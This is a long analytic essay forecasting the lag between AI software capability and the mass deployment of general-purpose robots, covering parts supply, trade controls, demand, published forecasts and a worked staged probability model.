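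Hands could change all these estimates. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and 50 more in its latest hands. (Denain and Rivière write that each hand has about 50, but the hand described earlier has 25 joints, so 50 is probably the total for both.) Hands like these nearly triple the number of actuators per robot, and they need gearboxes much smaller than most suppliers make. Force sensors are another difficulty because a few specialist companies calibrate them with little automation. Simple grippers can replace the hands, and for some jobs a robot can estimate force from its joints instead of using sensors, as one of Shan and colleagues' arms did. Manufacturers could therefore produce robots with simple grippers in large numbers before dexterous ones.

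**Processors and memory** depend on the United States more than most robot parts do. *Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoid makers rely on Nvidia's AI chips and software. An American export ban could therefore delay Chinese robots, at least until their makers adapted their software to other chips. Qualcomm now sells a processor for humanoids, and Tesla uses its own. McKinsey thinks the harder problem is combining chips, motor controllers and safety systems into a certified whole. Ten million robots with 128 gigabytes of memory each would use as much as about 107 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. A robot could carry less memory if a data centre ran its largest model, but the data centre would then need the memory.

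### Trade controls on finished robots

Trade controls may make the forecast for the United States different from the forecast for the world. TechNode reports that Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. TrendForce reports that in July the US Federal Communications Commission announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. In October, President Trump declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. His order begins with trade talks and sets no tariffs, but allows tariffs or quotas if the talks fail (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). According to Sun, the 180-day period for talks ends on 26 April 2027.

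Companies outside China make about 1,650 humanoids a year, or 3% of the world total of 55,000. Their output would have to double more than nine times to reach a million a year, compared with just over four times for world output. A US forecast that assumes free imports could therefore be several years too early if the US government blocks them, even if American robots have the best software.

### Weak demand has held output back

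In 2026 most buyers wanted humanoids for uses other than manual work. Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research took over 60% of first-half shipments, and reception and guide work about 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's figure for "industrial and commercial applications" is over 70%, but that category could include entertainment, such as robots hired to dance at theme parks. Demand for non-manual uses is limited, however many robots factories can make.

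Factories have expanded quickly when they had orders. AGIBOT took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000, according to The Robot Report. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, raised its 2026 shipment target for one series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. But AGIBOT's market share fell to 28.8% in the third quarter, or about 4,600 robots, slightly below its first-half average of 4,850 a quarter. AGIBOT had already made 5,000 robots in three months, so it could presumably have made more than 4,600 and was probably short of customers. It may also have been changing models or losing sales to rivals.

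Low demand also keeps robots expensive. McKinsey puts the cost of a humanoid's parts at $30,000 to $150,000, against a long-term target of under $20,000. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines for a few thousand robots, and without those lines the parts stay too expensive for most buyers. If a robot could do useful work, buyers could commit to large orders over several years, which would give suppliers a reason to build the lines.

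Past shipments are a poor guide to how fast factories could grow, because they mainly reflect demand for humanoids for shows and research. Output could speed up sharply once the software works, but if a manufacturer waits for proof before ordering production equipment, the time it takes to build the factory will add to the lag between software and physical capability. Building early would avoid that delay, but the manufacturer could end up with a stock of robots that can't do useful work.

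### Arms and wheels first

Many jobs don't require a robot with legs, and factories already make about ten times as many robot arms a year as humanoids. Output of arms is 570,000 a year, so it would take only 4.1 doublings to reach ten million. Denain and Rivière estimate that a surge in demand would cut the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. At that rate, output of arms could reach ten million a year in 3.4 to 5.5 years, although it has been growing far more slowly than output of humanoids.

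Arms also use fewer scarce parts. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 gearboxes, while an arm with seven joints needs about seven. Putting two arms on a wheeled base avoids the planetary gearboxes in a humanoid's legs, and the base can't fall over when the software is slow. Galbot, a Chinese company, launched a machine like this for heavy factory and warehouse work in January 2026. It can't climb stairs, but warehouses and most factory floors are flat.

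Upgrading existing robots could be quicker still, because it doesn't require new robot factories. If arm production followed its recent trend, factories made about 2.4 million robot arms between 2021 and 2025. Some could take on new work with better software, cameras and a different gripper. Many would be poor candidates because they stand behind safety fences, have no force sensing, or are already used all day for welding. But even if only one in ten were suitable, that would be 240,000 machines, more than four times the number of humanoids that manufacturers will ship in 2026.

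Homes have much less to upgrade. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots that factories make each year are vacuum cleaners without arms, so a robot that can do the laundry will almost always have to be a new machine.

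## Published forecasts and why they disagree

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that general-purpose robots were one or two years away. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Both could be right, because a robot with clumsy hands might still do plenty of useful work in 2028. Some published forecasts differ only because they are about different milestones. Others differ because forecasters disagree about how robots will improve, how quickly factories can make them, and who will buy them.

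### Short-lag forecasts

As recently as August, Wang's forecast was two or three years, according to 徐. Then GPT-6 Astra, with no training by Unitree, got a robot to recognise the colours on a palette, change paints and wash its brush. Wang now regrets not having believed in AI enough, and suggests robots might tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Wang also thinks GPT-7 might solve the whole problem of robot intelligence next year.

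None of this explains why the answer is one or two years rather than five. The room-tidying forecast is also vague enough to have come true already, since by October Figure's humanoids completed household tasks in unfamiliar homes 56% of the time. On a stricter reading, such as success in nine homes out of ten, it could easily fail.

Others in the field drew different conclusions from the same model. Jia Peng, a co-founder of the Chinese company 至简动力, thinks such models are still three to five years away from doing productive work. In a poll of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, about a third thought robotics research was over, but the largest group regarded general models as a tool.

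AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a much more detailed timetable. In it, AI can automate most white-collar jobs by October 2027. By mid-2028 a superintelligent AI runs special economic zones, where it directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. At the end of 2028 those factories make a million robots a month. The scenario's lag between AI that can automate most office work and mass production of robots is therefore about 14 months.

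The scenario's main precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. According to the scenario, a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But it buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other factories, which would have to expand too.

The timetable also looks very fast compared with current production. Factories make about 60,000 humanoids, four-legged robots and arms a month, so reaching a million a month would take about four doublings. If the surge began in mid-2028 from today's output, production would have to double every six weeks. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months in a surge run by ordinary managers. The scenario assumes that superintelligent designers and managers can close that gap, but there is no past case to test this against.

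In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for office work to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the scenario. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

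If the obstacle to robots is mostly AI, an earlier date for office work brings robots forward too. If the obstacles are mostly robot hands, factories and physical trials, robots will arrive at about the same time as before, and the lag between the two will be longer.

### Binder's growth calculation

Binder expects a short lag between software and physical capability, and argues that once an AI can do every remote job, it can also run robots, which can make more robots. The new part of the argument is an estimate of how fast an economy built this way could grow. Binder gives no date for the start of the lag, and in August 2026 considered AI systems "not close" to doing all the work that people do.

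Binder's estimate uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced the human workers in the tables with the robots and chips needed to do their jobs, then calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could grow while making all its own inputs. At that rate, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changed the result, because they were a small share of output.

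A simplified example shows why the result is so much faster than today's growth. Suppose $100 worth of machines and robots produces $80 worth of goods each year, and $10 worth of the machines wears out each year. If all the output goes into new machines, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as they do today, only $16 is left for machines. After replacing the worn-out ones, the stock grows by 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. There is little reason to invest more today because extra factories would have no one to staff them.

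People would still want to consume some of the output, and Binder calculates that if they consumed half, the economy would double every 20 months. The first doubling would take several years because so few robots exist at the start. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again two years after that.

Jobs that robots can't do would not stop this growth at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other tasks could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That reasoning is sound if the workers can move and retrain, but it works less well for scarce parts, because an industry-wide average can hide a shortage of one type of gearbox.

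Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when forecasting the date the economy will be transformed, but those few years could be most of the conversion lag.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) takes a middle view, in which robots come later than office automation and multiply more slowly than AI systems, but still very fast by historical standards. Forethought, a research organisation, describes it as a rough note. It divides the process into three stages:

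1. AI-directed human labour: people do the physical work, while AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells them how to do it better.
2. Fully autonomous robot factories: robots do the physical work, including making more robots.
3. Nanotechnology: very small machines build things, and they multiply faster because small objects are quicker to make.

The first stage needs no new robots, so it can begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and giving advice. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold. Advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds down. The figure for firms is the least convincing, because the best firms may owe part of their lead to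 better machines or locations, which advice can't supply.

This stage could delay robots. If AI makes manual workers more productive while former office workers compete for their jobs, a robot has to beat cheaper and better-organised labour to reach the cost milestone.

Forethought gives several reasons why robots should come later. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than manual work, and there is already plenty of data on how people do office work, while recording physical work is expensive. Once robots work, their numbers should also grow more slowly. A laboratory can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of robots takes years. Robot technology also improves more slowly. AI chips double their computing power per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that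 the equivalent doubling for robots takes one to four years.

#### How fast robots could make more robots

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both of which assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One estimate of how quickly manufacturing capital could double compares it with manufacturers' output. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $2.10 of machines, buildings and other physical capital for each dollar of value they added. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Labour costs and construction time would slow this, but running factories day and night could make up for the delay. Better management by AI might halve or quarter the doubling time, to about a year or less.

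The other is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's productivity, does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years to account for the high cost of building new factories quickly. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

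This second estimate depends heavily on how well the robot works. At a fifth of an average worker's speed, which is common for today's robots, the same machine would do only $24,000 worth of work a year and take more than four years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories. Payback that slow won't start an industrial explosion, even if the robot can do the job.

Forethought is also inconsistent about how long the first doubling will take. Its main text estimates around a year, while its appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and popular products such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years.

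Growth should then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls as the industry makes more of it. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. ARK Invest, an investment firm, estimates that robots need only one doubling, but doesn't provide the raw data. Forethought expects one to five doublings, and assumes that halving the cost doubles the growth rate.

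The table applies that rule to a thousandfold increase in the number of robots, which takes ten doublings. It assumes that the growth rate doubles in steps.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Total time if the first doubling takes 1 year | Total time if the first doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 30 years |

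Forethought's range therefore runs from 2 years to more than 20. A forecaster who quotes it should also give the assumed first doubling time and experience curve.

Forethought suggests that, at maximum speed, the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence because they show only that some physical things can double that fast. They also have little bearing on the next ten years, because nobody knows how to build a machine that reproduces the way flies do.

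### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018, many in the form "no earlier than", and scores them every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks scored two of the robot predictions as correct 18 months early.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Score or status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
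| A robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration |
| A robot carries packages from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 for deployed systems | Scored as correct |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Scored as correct |

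Brooks scored the last two early because eight of the ten years had passed with no real visible progress. Those predictions will probably prove correct, since 2028 is only 13 months away and no company seems close to deploying either robot. But GPT-6 Astra came out about five weeks after he scored them, so the lack of progress up to July is now weaker evidence about the years after 2028.

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon. It is a good test of whether Brooks has been too pessimistic, but it can't show how late the robots will be. Brooks's prediction that a robot that helps elderly people will arrive no earlier than 2028 will be equally correct if one arrives in 2029 or in 2060. Forecasters can use 2028 as a lower limit, but not as a median.

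The scoring also involves judgement. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks objects that this isn't what companies promised, because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks wants to count such predictions as accurate, but someone who judges the service only by whether it takes passengers where they want to go might disagree.

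Brooks bases his case for a long lag partly on touch and partly on how long new ideas take to mature. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration. He argues that forecasters go wrong when they apply the speed of one kind of change to another. 2036 is a sensible date for humanlike dexterity if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, but the estimate doesn't apply if it needs only a better combination of existing ideas. Shan and colleagues' connector tests support the view that existing ideas are enough for some tasks, since they combined a general model with a decades-old method of force control.

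In January, Brooks also listed twelve reasons to doubt the heads of humanoid companies, including that their robots had done no practical work, grasped things painfully slowly, and couldn't get up after a fall. Some of these reasons have since weakened. By July, AGIBOT claimed to have run robots on a tablet production line for 105 days, and Figure's humanoids had sorted packages at close to human speed. Other reasons still look strong, including that humanoids can't physically support an elderly person who is walking or getting out of bed.

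One of those company heads said that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than 200 times as many as manufacturers will ship in 2026, and Brooks considers such growth implausible. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket have grown by 38% a year for eight years. Brooks, writing separately about spaceflight, calls that rate very high for any complex technology. At that rate, humanoid production would take 16 years to go from 55,000 a year to ten million. This comparison may understate how fast humanoid production can grow, though, because a rocket is far bigger and more expensive than a robot, and humanoid production has more than tripled in the past year.

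### Economists, Epoch AI staff and Metaculus

Economists who expect AI to have small effects often start from modest assumptions about what it can do. Binder describes a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over ten years. The analysis essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level, and AI has already gone well beyond that.

A better argument for slow adoption holds even if AI is capable. Narayanan points out that factories took forty years to replace steam power with electricity, although electric motors worked well, because owners had to rebuild their factories to get the benefit. Robots might also require new layouts and safety rules, and many owners will wait until their existing equipment wears out.

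Epoch AI's staff don't all share this view. In a 2025 conversation, Sevilla, its director, and Edelman, its head of data and trends, discussed economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. They joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. Edelman expected people to adopt new AI abilities within a year or two, and possibly within months, because companies can add them to apps people already have.

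A software update could reach a robot arm that is already connected to the internet, but a kitchen without an arm would still need one installed. Edelman expected the harder delays to come from infrastructure and training, and for robots the infrastructure includes the machines. Adoption could therefore be quick in factories that already have suitable arms and much slower in homes.

The Metaculus estimates fall between Wang's and Brooks's. They give a 74% chance that a cheap robot able to learn from video will be on sale before 2030, and they put the arrival of a reliable household robot in 2032. Both estimates predate GPT-6 Astra. The first question covers only price, availability and learning, so it could resolve yes even if the robot were unreliable or few people had bought one.

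### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd found in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected slower AI progress than occurred. Even people known for early dates have had to move them earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues report that, as of August, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

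The record for robots is more mixed:

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: robots that clean bathrooms and cook by 2000–2010 | They still haven't arrived | Far too early |
| AI researchers, 2023: AI proves theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years | It took about three years | Far too late |
| The same researchers: AI can wire a new house in 17 years | Not yet | Open |
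| Brooks, 2018: no robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | None in use by July 2026 | Probably correct |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026: about 28,000 humanoids sold in China in 2026 | Chinese makers had probably passed this by September | Too low |

Todd's finding seems to hold for the parts of robotics that depend mainly on AI. 徐 reports that few people in the industry expected a general language model to overtake dedicated robot models in September. The finding doesn't hold for robots that work unsupervised around people, which forecasters have repeatedly expected too soon. Shipment forecasts have been too low, but most of the humanoids shipped went to shows, research and data collection, so shipments are weak evidence about useful work.

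Companies also have an incentive to promise too much, though their leaders' outlook can change quickly. According to Brooks, the Wall Street Journal found in December 2025 that many leaders of humanoid robot companies were trying to calm expectations. One compared today's robots to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready. Ten months later, Wang cut a forecast to one or two years. Forecasters should be wary of any estimate made within weeks of an impressive new model's release, including pessimistic estimates made just before it.

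The best correction therefore depends on the milestone. Recent experience suggests moving the date earlier for a benchmark score or first demonstration, while the older record suggests moving it later for reliable work in homes. But for most of the period that older record covers, robots lacked software that could understand a room. If that was the main obstacle and it is now gone, past disappointments may be a poor guide.

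### What each side would have to see

Most of the real disagreement is about five issues. The table gives the strongest version of each side's position, and not every forecaster holds all the views in a column.

| Issue | Short-lag view | Long-lag view | Evidence for a longer lag | Evidence for a shorter lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | An AI that can do every remote job can also run a robot | Physical skill needs research of its own, which could take decades | New models improve at coding but not on unfamiliar robots | A model with no robot training masters a new machine and a new task |
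| Data | Video, simulation and practice will supply enough | Video leaves out touch, so companies are collecting the wrong data | Ten times as much video barely improves contact-rich tasks | Skills learned with touch carry over to tasks that nobody recorded |
| Reliability | Robots will learn to notice and correct their own failures | The last few per cent will take years, as with self-driving cars | Success in unfamiliar homes stalls below 80% through 2027 | An independent test finds over 90% success in 100 unfamiliar homes |
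| Production | Factories can convert quickly, and robots will help to build more | Complex machines rarely multiply that fast for long | Buyers have to wait because gearboxes or screws run short | Output passes 200,000 humanoids in 2027 without part shortages |
| Demand | Robots that pay for themselves in months will attract huge investment | Cheap labour, safety rules and old buildings will hold buyers back | Companies finish pilots and don't order more | Factories place large repeat orders without subsidies |

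Recent evidence on transfer and data mostly favours the short-lag view. 徐 reports that a student gave GPT-6 Astra a single instruction, and after a day and a half in a simulator it had trained a policy that made a robot hand spin a pen. Researchers at Tsinghua University gave GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and showed it touch readings as images. Its average success rate on a benchmark of touch tasks rose from 76.3% with vision alone to 93.8%, and its success rate on pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. The researchers did no further training, which suggests that a general model can make some use of touch without a huge touch dataset.

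Preparing data is also getting cheaper. Labelling an hour of robot video costs about $88.50 with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and roughly $0.72 with a specialised Nvidia tool, though the two estimates use somewhat different methods. But labels don't add force data that a camera didn't record, so Brooks's objection still applies to ordinary video.

There is less evidence on reliability and demand, and it is less favourable. 徐 cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. A faster model could fix that, but no published test has shown a general-purpose robot succeeding in nine homes out of ten. Most factory projects are still pilots. If output rises in 2027, forecasters will need to check who is buying the robots, because more sales to theme parks wouldn't resolve the questions about reliability or demand.

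The issues also matter at different times. Transfer and data largely determine when robots first manage a task, and new models provide evidence on both every few months. Reliability takes longer to measure because that requires many trials in many places. Production can't be tested properly until buyers want millions of robots. An investor interested only in the first useful factory robot can mostly ignore the production dispute, but someone forecasting unemployment has to take a position on all five issues.

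## A worked forecast

When will one million general-purpose robots be doing paid manual work at the same time, without continuous human control? This question is about the scale milestone, so a forecaster also has to estimate how long robots will take to become capable, affordable and reliable.

"General-purpose" means one model of robot can take on a new job from instructions, without anyone recording demonstrations of that job. "Paid manual work" excludes dancing, greeting visitors and collecting training data. "Without continuous human control" means one attendant can look after at least ten robots. The robots can have legs, wheels or neither. If the question omitted "general-purpose", the answer might already be yes. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon has deployed over a million robots in its facilities, though most have limited autonomy.

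### Four stages

The table splits the wait into stages and gives durations in years. These are illustrative inputs, and other forecasters should substitute their own.

| Stage | Ends when | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Robots complete half of a varied set of unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar workplaces | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | Scores doubled in two months on one physical test, but models still can't load a washing machine |
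| Speed and cost | A completed job costs less than a worker paid $30 an hour | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | Fewer failures cut costs quickly, but the arms themselves are slow |
| Reliability | Robots work for an hour between requests for help | 1 | 3 | 8 | Robots on one tablet line already do, but the best model in a warehouse picking test lasted four minutes |
| Production | One million robots are at work | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | Depends on the first year's output and how fast it grows |

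The production figures come from adding up each year's output. If manufacturers build 150,000 suitable robots in the first year and double output every year, they will have built 1.05 million after three years. The low case starts at 500,000, about as many humanoids as today's gearbox supply allows, and also doubles every year. The high case starts at 60,000 and doubles every two years. (If robots wore out after three years, the high case would take almost a year longer, because some of the output would only replace old machines.)

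The range for production is wide because even short-term forecasts have been unstable. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of 2026 Chinese humanoid shipments from 14,000 in January to 28,000, and then to 50,000 by late June.

### Adding up the stages

If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the forecaster adds the durations. The middle case is 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 3 = 9 years.

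In practice the stages will overlap. Engineers can work on cost and reliability at the same time, so that stage takes as long as the slower of the two. Factories can start expanding before that stage is finished, because some customers have jobs easy enough for imperfect robots, and those robots can receive better software later. Suppose production starts halfway through the work on cost and reliability. In the middle case, capability takes 1.5 years, production starts 1.5 years after that, and the millionth robot is at work three years later, for a total of 6 years.

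| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in sequence | 3.5 years (mid-2030) | 9 years (end of 2035) | 23 years (end of 2049) |
| Overlapping stages | 2.5 years (mid-2029) | 6 years (end of 2032) | 15 years (end of 2041) |

Letting the stages overlap moves the middle date three years earlier, even though each stage is as hard as before. The rest of the example uses the overlapping version.

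The middle total may not be the date by which the forecaster should expect even odds. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, explains that when two tasks run side by side, the project can't continue until both are finished. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%.

To apply this to the robots, suppose that each stage has a 25% chance of taking its low duration, a 50% chance of its middle one and a 25% chance of its high one. Cost and reliability then each have a 75% chance of being finished within three years, but if they are independent, the chance that both will be finished by then is only 56%.

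### Why the stages are linked

The stages are not independent, because some causes affect several of them. A weak general model, for example, would delay all three. A stronger one can do more unfamiliar jobs. It also detects more of its own mistakes, which improves reliability, and wastes fewer attempts, which cuts costs.

Demand links production to the other stages. Once robots pay for themselves, customers place large orders and manufacturers build factories. Each robot then becomes cheaper as output grows. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that every doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar energy, and gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. At 20% per doubling, the 4.2 doublings between today's output and a million robots a year would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $39,000. At 5% the robot would cost about $81,000, and at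 40% about $12,000.

A short capability stage could make the production stage longer, because manufacturers would have had little time to prepare before robots became capable.

GAO notes that when task durations are correlated, very short and very long projects both become more likely, while the average changes little. Project planners usually estimate the odds by simulation, drawing random durations thousands of times. Four stages with three possible durations each give only 81 combinations, so a forecaster can calculate the odds exactly. In the "fully linked" column below, all four stages are fast, middling or slow together.

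| One million robots at work by the end of | Independent stages | Fully linked stages | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| 2032 | 38% | 75% | 56% |
| 2034 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 2040 | 98% | 75% | 87% |

Fully linking the stages, rather than treating them as independent, reduces the average wait only from 7.9 years to 7.4, but it raises the chance of success by 2029 from 1% to 25%. With independent stages, the chance of success reaches 50% at the end of 2034, two years later than the date based on the middle total, because delays in these inputs are longer than speed-ups and any of several stages can be delayed.

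Nobody has measured how strong the links are, so the last column uses the average. On these inputs, the forecast is a 13% chance of success by the end of 2029, a 56% chance by the end of 2032, and a 13% chance of no success by the end of 2040.

### Common mistakes, on the same numbers

#### Extending a short trend

If the five-week doubling time that Playground measured between September and November 2026 lasted for three years, the leading model's odds of outscoring an older one would grow by a factor of more than two billion. At the earlier five-month pace, they would grow by a factor of about 150.

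Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to judge how much a short trend is worth. They pretended not to know the later costs of 53 technologies, forecast them from earlier data, and measured the errors. Their basic formula for the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

where *m* is the number of past data points and *τ* is the number of periods ahead. The result is in units of the squared size of a typical random change in one period. The *τ* term is there because random changes accumulate. The *τ*² ÷ *m* term is there because the forecaster may have misjudged the trend itself, and that error grows with every period.

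With 24 monthly data points, the typical error a year ahead is about 4.4 times an ordinary monthly fluctuation. With four data points it is 12 times. With three, the formula divides by zero. (Farmer and Lafond studied costs, mostly over many years, so this is only a rough guide to robot ratings.)

A forecaster who trusted the five-week trend would probably give all three software stages their low durations. With production still at three years, the total would fall from 6 years to 4, and the forecast date would move from the end of 2032 to the end of 2030.

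#### Multiplying many probabilities

Each stage has a 75% chance of taking no longer than its middle duration. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 32% chance of a million robots by the end of 2032, compared with 38% to 75% in the table. The multiplication is too pessimistic because it ignores the links between stages and requires every stage to finish on schedule, although a quick stage can make up for a slow one. If the forecaster split each stage in two and gave every part a 75% chance, the answer would fall to 10% with no new information about the robots.

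Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities and estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. One of the ten was a 60% chance that somebody invents cheap, good robots and builds enough of them. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that they haven't missed another route and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

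Small changes to such inputs change the product a lot. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. If the mean were 79%, the product would be 10%, and if it were 90%, the product would be 35%.

jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on how this kind of estimate goes wrong. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the success of the earlier stages. They overlook alternative routes. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

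All three problems can affect a robot forecast. Someone estimating the reliability stage should imagine a world in which robots already do half of all unfamiliar jobs, which probably means much better models than today's. Someone whose forecast requires a million humanoids will miss the possibility that upgraded robot arms reach the same milestone first. But jefftk is right that the method is sound when the probabilities are conditional. Businesses routinely multiply the success rates of successive steps to estimate how many people will become customers, with fairly good results.

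Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also consider five possible disruptions that the four stages leave out: regulation, deliberate delay on the advice of AI, war, pandemics and economic depression. Their figures imply a 62% chance that at least one of these prevents success by 2043. That seems high, but the four-stage model makes success certain by the end of 2041, which is clearly too confident. A forecaster should reserve some probability for success coming later or not at all.

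#### Treating a demonstration as deployment

Suppose someone watches GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt and concludes that only the production stage remains. Setting the other stages to zero gives a total of three years, half the middle estimate, and a forecast of the end of 2029.

Rivière and Denain avoid this mistake by rating each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment. In February they rated Figure's package sorting as validated in the laboratory, because the robot had worked for an hour with over 95% reliability but they knew of no real deployment. They rated connecting the cables inside a PC one step lower, because robots had mostly managed connectors that were easy to reach.

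Counting shipments can lead to the same error. In January 2026, Counterpoint expected the total number of humanoids installed to pass 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car-making taking about 72% of annual installations, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The forecast could be right about the number of robots, since at the third quarter's pace, shipments since the start of 2025 will pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. But it could be badly wrong about the work they do, because manufacturing and logistics took only 18% in the first half of 2026.

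#### Assuming that today's bottleneck stays fixed

Reliability is the longest of the three software stages in the middle case. A breakthrough that cut it from three years to six months would bring the date forward by only nine months, because the work on cost would still take a year and a half and production would still take three years.

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic about a bottleneck. Benjie Holson, who designed the Robot Olympics, thought that inserting a key would require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned the task from demonstrations, without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

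The same applies to parts. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect gearbox supply to at least double by 2028. A forecaster who held supply at today's level would rule out the low production case, which needs a rate of a million robots a year in its second year.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values, where the total is 6 years.

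| Input | Total with the low or early value | Total with the high or late value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 years | 9.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Speed and cost | 6 years | 6.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Reliability | 5.25 years | 9.5 years | 4.25 years |
| Production | 4.5 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| When production starts | 4.5 years (as soon as robots are capable) | 7.5 years (once they are also cheap and reliable) | 3 years |

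Capability, reliability and production affect the forecast date about equally. Faster production would bring the date forward most, and slow progress on capability or reliability would delay it most. The cost stage hardly affects the date because reliability usually takes longer. If reliability took only one year, changing the cost stage from its low value to its high value would add a year and a half.

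The ranking also depends on how much the stages overlap. If they ran strictly in sequence, reliability would make the largest difference, seven years.

Changing one input at a time leaves out the links between stages. If better or worse general models shift all three software stages together, the total ranges from 4 to 13 years, twice as wide as the range from varying production alone. Given these inputs, a forecaster with limited time should study how quickly general models are improving at unfamiliar physical work before studying factories.

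### What to watch

The thresholds below, like the durations, are judgements. Each has a deadline so that a forecaster can't keep waiting for favourable evidence.

| Indicator | Latest value | Move the date earlier if | Move the date later if |
|---|---|---|---|
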